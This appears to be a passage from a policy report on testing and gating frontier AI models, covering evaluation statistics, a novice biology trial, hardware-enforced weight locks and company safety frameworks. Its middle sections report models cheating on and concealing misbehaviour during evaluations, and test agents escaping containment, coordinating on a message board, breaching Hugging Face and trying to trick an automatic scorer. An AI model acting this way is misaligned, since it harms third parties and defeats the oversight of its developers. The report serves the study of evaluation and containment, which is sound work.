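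Testers check whether a capable model will misuse its ability by giving it opportunities to do so and watching what it does, as OpenAI did with its decoys. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so testers also need records of how the model has behaved in ordinary work. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told METR about incidents during internal use in which the model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because a company that notices these problems would probably notice worse ones. But a cleaner record in a later model would not automatically reassure METR. It thinks checking such a record requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers don't get in an ordinary evaluation before release.

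METR focused on what Sol could do because it considers limited ability the main thing preventing current models from causing a catastrophe by escaping control. As models improve, limited ability will stop being a reason to pass them. Developers will then have to show that their safeguards work or that their models are trustworthy, and both are harder to test.

### Why absence is hard to prove

A single success proves that a model can do a task, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't bring it out. Bringing out an ability, called elicitation, includes writing good instructions, supplying tools, fine-tuning the model and giving it enough computing power.

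Computing power alone can change the result of an evaluation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking ability partly by the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. To keep results comparable from year to year, AISI allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple set of tools. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that these limits understate what models can do. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that the measure no longer works. In larger simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects results would improve further with more.

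Tools and fine-tuning methods also improve after the test. A developer that publishes a model's weights in March cannot know what people will be able to do with them in December. Testers can allow for this by setting the pass mark well below the level they consider dangerous, but they have to guess the margin.

The number of attempts sets a further limit. Suppose a model has an unknown probability p of succeeding in each independent attempt. The probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n failures, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made so many failures less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

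p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^0.1, or about 26%. A model that would succeed one time in four could therefore fail all ten attempts by chance.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
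| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Above about 30 attempts, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts. Even 1% may be too high, because an attacker who tried 100 times at that rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula also assumes that the testers' attempts resemble an attacker's. Three hundred failures with poor tools show only that the model rarely succeeds with poor tools. More attempts reduce the role of luck but cannot correct for weak elicitation, so a rule that sets the number of attempts should also specify the tools, the computing budget and the testers' expertise.

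### A trial with 153 novices

Language models do well on written questions about virology, but a gatekeeper needs to know whether they help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

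Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, because so few people succeeded. So the models could have reduced the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because the tasks were much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

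An analysis that pooled all five tasks, which was not planned beforehand, suggested that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two upper limits are the same by coincidence. This estimate is more precise, but its interval still runs from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

Finer measurements suggest that the models did help a little. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In cell culture, one of the five tasks, 69% of this group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. That difference was slightly too small to be statistically significant.

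The trial also shows how much results depend on elicitation. Participants had four hours of training in using language models. Two fifths of those with models never uploaded an image to one, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Better-trained users might have got more out of the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But a test based only on written questions would have overstated how much the models helped, since high scores on such questions did not translate into finished laboratory work.

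### A model that cheated

METR measures a model's software ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

Sol was much harder to measure because it cheated. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. On some tasks, Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. Its measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

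| How METR scored cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Scoring cheating as failure can underestimate ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work properly. Scoring it as success credits the model with software work it did not do. Excluding those attempts removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. If a gate blocked models with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would pass when cheating is scored as failure, which is the standard method, and fail under either of the other two.

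METR considered none of the figures robust but still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and had not reached the critical level of self-improvement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI itself had supplied. This is reasonable as a forecast, but a gate needs tests partly to catch a model that departs from the trend.

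### Two versions of one model

AISI built a simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take over the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

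AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, luck would produce a difference at least this large in about 37% of such comparisons. But the newer version probably was better, because it also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it.

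Cooling Tower is a simulation meant to test whether a model can attack industrial equipment. The earlier version failed because it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers, so the test showed little about its ability to attack anything beyond them. AISI warned against concluding from this failure that the model could not attack industrial equipment.

Given these results, a gate's decision would depend heavily on its pass mark and on which version the testers received. If the gate failed any model that finished The Last Ones even once, both versions would fail. If it failed only models that finished at least half their attempts, the earlier version would pass and the newer one would not. Epoch AI points out that some published benchmark results for Mythos Preview came from an early version, much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. A pass should therefore apply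 only to the exact weights that the testers examined.

Finishing the simulation also leaves it uncertain how dangerous the model would be in the real world, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

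### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Measuring a model's dangerous abilities requires letting the model use them, and in 2026 several such tests did real damage. The most serious was OpenAI's July test of hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. The test mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but it also included Sol. OpenAI (2026) explained when it disclosed the intrusion that it had switched off the classifiers that normally prevent hacking to measure the models' maximum ability. The models had no direct access to the internet.

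The agents found flaws in the systems that separated them from the internet and from one another. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

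OpenAI at first thought the agents were looking for the benchmark's answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents' effort was wasted because OpenAI's own scorer didn't have the check they were trying to defeat.

No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. As models improve, testers such as AISI need harder tasks to tell them apart, but nearly impossible tasks can lead persistent agents to look for forbidden ways to succeed. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken or impossible task, or to stop safely.

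OpenAI could have stopped the test earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use the message board and other agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team repaired the affected system and hacking tests resumed, but within days the agents were back on the internet.

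Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its data were affected. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. It later encrypted the research model and restricted access to it.

### Breaches during misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that Anthropic found six runs in which models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. An outside company had set up the tests incorrectly, so the internet connection was real even though the instructions described a simulation without internet access. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to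 PBS, the earliest incident was in April.

Anthropic explained that these models had kept their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. Its review began on 23 July, so the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. Six runs in 141,006 is roughly one in 23,500, so someone who checked 300 of those runs at random would have had only about a 1.3% chance of finding one. Testers therefore need to monitor every run automatically rather than rely on spot checks.

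Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, during a test conducted by the firm Irregular. The public learned of it in September. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the breach to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said that Gemini had treated the sites as part of the test and stopped each time before doing further damage. Google saw no need to announce the incidents because it thought the safety checks had worked.

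Meta also disclosed a breach during testing and said that its model had neither escaped a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced attack. Irregular had run the Anthropic tests too, and ETV Bharat links Meta's case to the same firm. Irregular said that Google's problem was the same one that had affected other AI companies and that it had since fixed all known issues. If a gate relied on a few specialist testers, one firm's mistake could similarly affect most leading developers at once.

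### Where dangerous tests can run

For the misconfigured tests, someone other than the firm that built the test environment could have checked whether it was connected to the internet. That check would not have been enough in the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in an environment that OpenAI had tested. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

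A hacking test for a leading model should therefore run on computers that share no services with the developer's other systems and have no route to the internet. Anthropic's tests at least ran on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Such access would be especially worrying for a gate that keeps weights locked, because an agent that controls the computers it runs on might be able to copy its own weights.

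Testers who completely isolate a model cannot see how it would deal with real websites and defenders. They have to build imitations, such as The Last Ones, which miss some of what an attacker would meet. The test is safer, but it gives weaker evidence of what the model would do in the real world.

Measuring a model's full ability requires switching off its refusals, but monitoring can stay on, because a monitor that only watches doesn't lower the model's score. OpenAI had monitored many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests from which its agents escaped. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Somebody also has to be willing to stop a test, as the June alert shows.

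A law that requires tests of hacking ability makes developers run their most dangerous models with some safeguards removed. It should therefore regulate the test site as well as the pass mark, and require testers to show that their containment is adequate before they start.

### Time and independence of testers

Developers often set the terms for outside testing. For its evaluation of Sol, METR had online access to the finished model, a version without guardrails, and the model's unedited written reasoning, so it could test the model without holding a copy of the weights. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it says the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI could still legally block any conclusion about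 risk that depended on information not yet public. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR and Redwood had unusually good access when they investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and METR called this an excellent precedent. But Axios reports that they had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and their assignment covered 7 to 13 July. The agents had used the message board since May, and OpenAI investigated the earlier warning signs itself.

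Funding can also raise doubts about independence. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of technology companies, gave money to the novice trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues limited the Forum's influence by registering their plan in advance and by not telling the people who assessed the results who had used a model. The funders had no authority over the design. A gate could adopt similar precautions, and could also require testers to send their findings directly to the gatekeeper, so that a developer could not block an unwelcome conclusion. Some bills would license evaluators, but a licence alone would not give testers more time or the right to publish.

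Even a completely independent tester needs time. The novice trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and its results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the trial. The full 30 days of government access under President Trump's June 2026 order would be too short for such a trial. A gatekeeper who wants laboratory evidence would have to delay most releases by months or accept results from an older model. The gatekeeper could instead screen every model with quick automatic tests and run longer trials only on those that come close to a threshold.

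### Who bears the burden of an unclear result

Some results will remain unclear even with good testers and enough time, so a gate needs a default rule for them. It can approve the model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or keep it locked until the developer shows that it is safe enough. Without other evidence, a model with any of the three unclear results described above would pass under the first rule and stay locked under the second. So far, companies have mostly chosen the rule for themselves.

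| Result | Default of approval | Default of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Novice trial | Approve: no significant increase in success | Refuse: success may have more than doubled |
| Sol's time horizon | Approve: no reliable measurement above the limit | Refuse: no reliable measurement below the limit |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | Approve: no proof that it can beat active defenders | Refuse: no proof that it can't |

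The novice trial also shows how often each default could go wrong. If a model doubled beginners' success rate, a trial with a 36% chance of detecting this would miss it 64% of the time, and the model would then pass under a default of approval. Under a default of refusal, the developer would have to show that the model did not double the success rate. Even if the model gave no help at all, with success rates of about 6% the trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for a 50% chance of showing this. A harmless model could therefore easily remain locked because the trial was too small.

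The default also affects how hard a developer tries to find problems. If an inconclusive test counts as a pass, the developer benefits from a short test with weak elicitation. If it counts as a failure, the developer has a reason to pay for more attempts and better tools, and to give testers enough access to reach a firm conclusion. The developer is also usually best able to do this, since it has the weights, the computing power and records of the model's behavior in internal use.

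Nobody can prove that a model completely lacks an ability, so a rule that denies permission by default can become a permanent ban unless it specifies what evidence is enough. For example, it could require no successes in 300 attempts with a stated budget and set of tools, or a trial that rules out a doubling of the success rate. If a model has the dangerous ability, the rule could instead let the developer show that its safeguards hold, provided that the weights stay secure.

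Whether a wrong approval is worse than a wrong refusal depends partly on whether each can be undone. When a test of an online service gives an unclear result, it may be sensible to approve the service with limited access and continued monitoring. For published weights, a wrong approval is permanent, but a better test can reverse a wrong refusal within months. If a model might be dangerous, refusing to publish its weights is therefore the better default, as long as the developer has a right to a new test by a fixed date.

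## Keeping weights locked until the tests are passed

In ordinary training, the developer has a usable copy of the model from the first checkpoint, and only a law or company rule stops the developer from using or publishing the weights. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would make the chips enforce that restriction instead. Three linked papers from April 2025 explain how this could work and how much of it still needs research.

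### The parts of a flexHEG

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second, smaller processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a mesh of fine wires inside the enclosure's walls. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if somebody cuts or drills through the wall. Other sensors detect unusual temperatures or radiation, and a battery keeps everything running if the power fails. Dalrymple also proposes that the enclosure emit ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise to mask signals that might reveal what the chip is computing.

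Heat and repairs make this harder than protecting a bank card. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the barrier must either be very thin or let coolant through. Chips also break. Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 405B on 16,000 chips had 466 interruptions, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. If nobody may open an enclosure, operators must either keep spare chips inside it or replace the whole unit.

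When the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys, which makes the encrypted data on it unreadable. It can also permanently disable the AI chip. The mechanism for this is separate from the smaller processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

The smaller processor, called the guarantee processor, checks each job against a set of signed rules. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through it, so it can block a job or encrypt the results. It is much too slow to repeat all the AI chip's work, but it could recompute a random sample. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be as fast as one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it rechecked one result in 192, a developer that falsified 1,000 results would have only about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection.

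Large models run on many chips at once, so the links between chips need protection too. Each guarantee processor creates a temporary key, encrypts it, and sends it only to approved devices. Someone who taps a cable then sees only encrypted data. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting the fast links of an Nvidia H100 chip would take about 3% of its computing power, though dedicated circuits might reduce this.

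The rules can be changed, but the guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough authorised parties have signed it, for example five out of seven governments. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months, and a device without current rules stops working, so owners can't ignore updates they dislike. Dalrymple wanted updates to be possible every ten minutes in case of an emergency.

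### What the gatekeeper may and may not do

Dalrymple defines a flexHEG by the requirements it meets, and the most important ones divide control between the owner and the authority that sets the rules. The owner must be able to trust that the hardware will never help anyone else read or alter its data, even after later updates. The authority can only deny computation, but it must be able to do so even if the owner resists with a foreign government's help. A device that somebody breaks open should end up useless and empty.

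The authority's rules must be public, although some details, such as the contents of a hacking test, can stay confidential. The parties should also be able to permanently rule out certain future restrictions. All of this must work in a data centre with no outgoing connection, because a dangerous model could escape through a channel meant for reporting to the authority. Updates could arrive through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

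Under these requirements, a gatekeeper can keep Arden's weights locked but can't read, change or copy them. Arden can't take a usable copy either, because the rules can forbid exporting the weights.

### One training run, step by step

In Arden's original run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, any three of five outside key-holders could release the weights. With flexHEG chips, the same run could go as follows.

1. Arden declares which chips it will use, how much compute it plans to spend and what kind of training it will do.
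2. The guarantee processors load the current rules and check the signatures on them. Under these rules, weights from a run of this size may leave the chips only in encrypted form until the model has passed its tests.
3. During training, checkpoints go to ordinary storage, but only the approved chips can decrypt them.
4. The testers send encrypted questions and grading software to the chips. The guarantee processors calculate a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, to confirm that the testers are examining the right model.
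5. The chips sign a statement that contains the hash, the version of the test and the score, and send it to the key-holders. Arden doesn't see the questions, and the key-holders don't see the weights.
6. The key-holders release the key or refuse.

A standard way to split the key is to encode it in a curve. Suppose the key is 7 and the curve is y = 7 + 2x + x². The five key-holders receive the points at x = 1 to 5, where y is 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three key-holders can use their points to work out the curve and find the key, which is the value of y at x = 0. Two points are consistent with every possible key, so two key-holders learn nothing about it. Real systems apply the same principle with enormous numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

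Alternatively, the chips could keep the key and wait for signatures from three of the five, as they do for rule updates. This is probably safer, because three dishonest people with shares of the key could secretly open a stolen encrypted file, whereas a signed order could specify which weights go to which machines.

The trigger also depends on an accurate count of compute. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, including A's 2,000. A would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the correct total is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this double counting by keeping a separate entry for every chip, in this case 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. The list for a million chips is about 30 megabytes.

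Arden might also disguise the results of one run as new data for another. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the chips should accept outside data only after an auditor's approval or a long delay. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ FLOP and the delay were three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP through ten restarts would take at least 30 months.

Automatic tests fit this procedure best. In a trial with volunteers, the model's answers would have to leave the chips as text, and testers who wanted to fine-tune the model would need permission to alter a copy on the chips. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, many safety properties are still too vague to be checked automatically on a chip. Someone has to interpret the scores, which is a reason to have human key-holders instead of a rule that releases the weights at a fixed pass mark.

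### What can follow a refusal

After a refusal, Arden still has an encrypted model. Arden can load the last checkpoint onto the approved chips, train the model further and apply for another test. The testers should then use new questions, because Arden can learn something from even a bare score about which changes help the model pass.

The gatekeeper could instead allow what the flexHEG designers call controlled deployment, in which the model runs only on listed devices, with its safeguards in place, and nobody can extract the weights. This would suit a model that is safe only with filters, but not one that might attack the computers it runs on.

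The remaining option for such a model is deletion. If everyone who holds the key or a share of it destroys what they hold, all the encrypted copies become useless, including forgotten backups. But then no one can retest the model with a better test or study what went wrong. Keeping the encrypted file is also risky, because a thief could store a copy until someone finds a way to decrypt it. Dalrymple therefore wants the hardware to support encryption that future quantum computers couldn't break.

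### Hard cases

K2-Horizon's pre-training produced about 1,800 checkpoints. If one key opened all of a run's checkpoints, Arden could train the final version to refuse dangerous requests, submit it, pass the test, and then use an earlier checkpoint without that training. Each checkpoint therefore needs its own key, and a release should cover only the weights whose hash appears in the test result. Researchers often copy checkpoints to other machines to study them, and they would find it inconvenient to have to do that work on the approved chips.

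Text the model generates can still leave while its weights are locked. Before the test, Arden could have the model generate a trillion tokens and train a smaller model on them. If the smaller model also trained on flexHEG chips, the compute record could be attached to the text, and the larger model's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would make the smaller one subject to the gate too. If it trained on ordinary chips, nothing would make it subject to the gate. The gatekeeper could limit how much text leaves before the test. At about four characters per token, one gigabyte holds 250 million tokens, which is far less than a trillion but might still be enough to teach the smaller model a narrow skill.

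Dalrymple also proposes letting people run a model without being able to fine-tune it. The weights would stay encrypted for particular devices, which would let the model answer questions but block any operation that changes it, so users couldn't fine-tune away its safeguards. Unlike customers of an online service, they would run the model privately on their own hardware, and whoever granted access couldn't withdraw it, even if somebody discovered a new danger a year later. A permission that expires would solve this problem, but users would lose the independence that Dalrymple wants them to have. Blocking fine-tuning also requires chips to recognise when a job is adjusting weights, and Petrie and Aarne list that check among those that researchers still have to develop.

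If Arden changes the weights after passing, the hash no longer matches and the chips can require a new test. Harmless changes, such as storing the weights less precisely to save space, also alter the hash, so the rules would need a list of permitted changes or a quick retest. Once weights have left the chips unencrypted, no rule can stop anyone from fine-tuning them or merging them with other models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that such changes are unlikely to improve a model much more than a tenfold increase in training compute would. A regulator worried about models at 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore let weights leave freely only below 10²⁵ FLOP.

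Arden could also train many small models, each below the threshold, and have outside software send each question to the most suitable one. The chips would detect only small, seemingly unrelated runs. The combined system should be less capable than a single model of the same total size, and a regulator who received basic records of every run might notice dozens of similar ones happening at once.

### Cost, time and unsolved problems

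In Dalrymple's original vision, chips would enforce international rules by themselves, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which he co-wrote, concedes that this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't detect malicious intent, and nobody could justifiably trust a new kind of tamper-proof device without sometimes inspecting it, which requires knowing where it is. The paper still expresses confidence that some variant of flexHEG is feasible, but it predicts that early versions will compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

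Petrie and Aarne think their proposed research programme could produce a working version for $10 million to $100 million. If the parts are easy to add to existing machines, deployment could follow within two to four years. Otherwise, chip manufacturers would have to build them into new designs. That would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, including one to four years to change the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier development. They wanted flexHEGs ready by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction. On the slower route, a manufacturer that began when the paper appeared would finish between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.

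They give no firm estimate of the running cost. They guess that developers would tolerate a 1–2% increase in typical circumstances, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with strong support from leaders.

A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and rated on-chip metering of computation, including the flexHEG version, as "requires R&D", its category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which measures a chip's power consumption. Several components exist separately, such as processors that accept only signed software. Companies also sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small cryptographic processors, but engineers would have to adapt them to the size and heat of AI chips.

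The automatic checks are also unfinished. If each of 100,000 chips recorded its operations at 10 kilobytes per second, the combined record would grow by a gigabyte per second, so the guarantee processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance would drop if all of a chip's traffic had to pass through one processor.

Locking weights is limited by physical security. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they can't say at what cost per device. This matters more for locked weights than for compute limits, because a developer would have to tamper with thousands of chips to exceed a compute limit secretly, but a thief might need to break into only one device to get a model's weights. If Arden ran copies of its model on 10,000 devices, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance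 of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. A locked model should therefore be on as few devices as possible.

### Locks that exist now

Confidential computing, which cloud companies already sell, performs some of a flexHEG's functions. It protects data while a chip is using it. The chip sets up an enclave, a protected area whose memory it encrypts with a key the cloud company can't read. Before sending anything to the enclave, a user can check what software is running there. The chip calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads and signs the results with a secret key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The user compares these hashes with the expected ones and sends the data only if all the hashes match.

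In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an Nvidia H100. The private questions came from MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. The testers never received the weights, and Google never saw the questions. A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the British AI safety institute had used only GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of data. Trask and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the extra computation at less than 5%.

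The pilot shows that the evaluation step can work with a commercial model, but it didn't lock anything, because Google kept its own copy of the weights. A lock would require training inside enclaves from the first step, so that no unprotected copy ever existed, and would have to stop the developer from training outside them. Petrie and Aarne point out that confidential computing can prove which software ran but can't force anyone to use it. Its protection also fails if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer conspire. In this pilot Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the testers were relying mainly on the chip manufacturers.

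Other methods of holding weights rely on buildings and people. An isolated data centre has no network connection through which weights could leave, but K2-Horizon fits on a single disk, so guards also have to control what staff carry out. If the centre needs some connection, for example to answer testers' questions, it can limit how much data leaves each day. At one gigabyte a day, copying K2-Horizon's 758 gigabytes would take more than two years. Under two-person control, nobody can copy the weights alone. This protects against a rogue employee, but it restrains the company only if one of the two people works for the gatekeeper. Resident inspectors could be that second person, and could also check cables, seals and camera recordings. They would need technical expertise and access to the company's secrets.

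| Method | What it contributes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Encrypted memory and proof of which software ran | The developer using it, and no conspiracy between cloud company and chip manufacturer |
| Isolated data centre | No network route for the weights | Control of disks and visitors |
| Two-person control | No copying by one person acting alone | Two people with different employers |
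| Resident inspectors | Someone on site who can notice and report a breach | Expertise, access and independence |
| flexHEG | Automatic blocking of unencrypted exports | Hardware still at the research stage |

Combining existing methods might be enough for a national law. A company that cheats its own government has to keep its employees quiet, so Petrie and Aarne expect the fear of whistleblowers to limit such schemes to a few trusted people, though they acknowledge that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the company's emissions fraud. A government that secretly broke a treaty could use hundreds of specialists, and rival governments might refuse to let foreign inspectors see their most advanced models. FlexHEG would be most useful for treaties between such rivals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* accepts that simpler methods could be ready sooner and might make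 FlexHEG unnecessary between states that trust each other enough.

### Surveillance, state control and shared flaws

Critics may worry that a processor that monitors every job will become a tool for spying. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reply that the system can produce proofs without revealing the underlying data, that owners would know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand, and that governments can already carry out surveillance without it. But inspections would require a register of chips and their owners. The designers also doubt that early versions could permanently rule out harmful updates, so Dalrymple's promise of privacy under any future update is still a goal for now. A later government could add a rule that stops chips from working unless they report what they are doing.

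Expiring rules also let whoever signs the renewals switch off other people's chips. Aarne and Petrie would divide this power among a few major states or groups of states. All of them would have to sign new rules, but a majority could extend existing ones, so no single state could shut everything down by withholding its signature. However, the state most willing to take risks could veto any stricter rule. In a purely national scheme, one government might control all the signatures and could then shut everything down alone.

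As a further safeguard, chips could always permit some basic uses, such as any job on a small enough cluster. The designers would also restrict enforcement to specialised AI chips, not personal devices. However, if a basic permission had a loophole, nobody could close it without the chip owners' cooperation.

Private companies would have power too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that Nvidia dominates the design of leading AI chips and TSMC dominates their manufacture, so flexHEG would depend on the cooperation of very few firms. Older chips without it would also stay in use for years.

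Because every chip would use the same design, one flaw could affect all of them. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds such a flaw, frees its own chips from the rules and then refuses to sign the update that would fix the flaw, while everyone else remains bound. They think this could make rules enforced by the chips unacceptable to major states. They expect agreements in which chips only verify compliance to be more stable, because the other parties can respond as soon as they detect cheating. Relying on verification is reasonable for limits on training but not for locked weights, because even if verification revealed that Arden had copied its model, the copy would already exist.

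The designers also suggest that two rival groups of countries could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. One group's enclosure could go inside the other's. An attacker would then need a flaw in both designs, although the extra parts would add to the cost. Dalrymple argues that mathematical proof can eliminate exploitable software bugs, as a US military research programme showed between 2013 and 2017, but applying this to AI chips would take a lot of work, including on Nvidia's drivers. He is less sure about protecting hardware from physical attack. A gatekeeper would therefore still need guards and inspectors around the chips, so that someone who knew of a flaw in the enclosure would have to get past them to use it.

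## Gates that AI companies set for themselves

Chips that could enforce a gate are still being researched, so today the gate on a new model is usually a rule written by its developer. Companies publish these rules in documents called frontier safety frameworks. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

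### How a framework works as a gate

A framework sets capability thresholds for a few severe harms, most often biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for each. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help. OpenAI may not deploy a model at High until it has adequate safeguards. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

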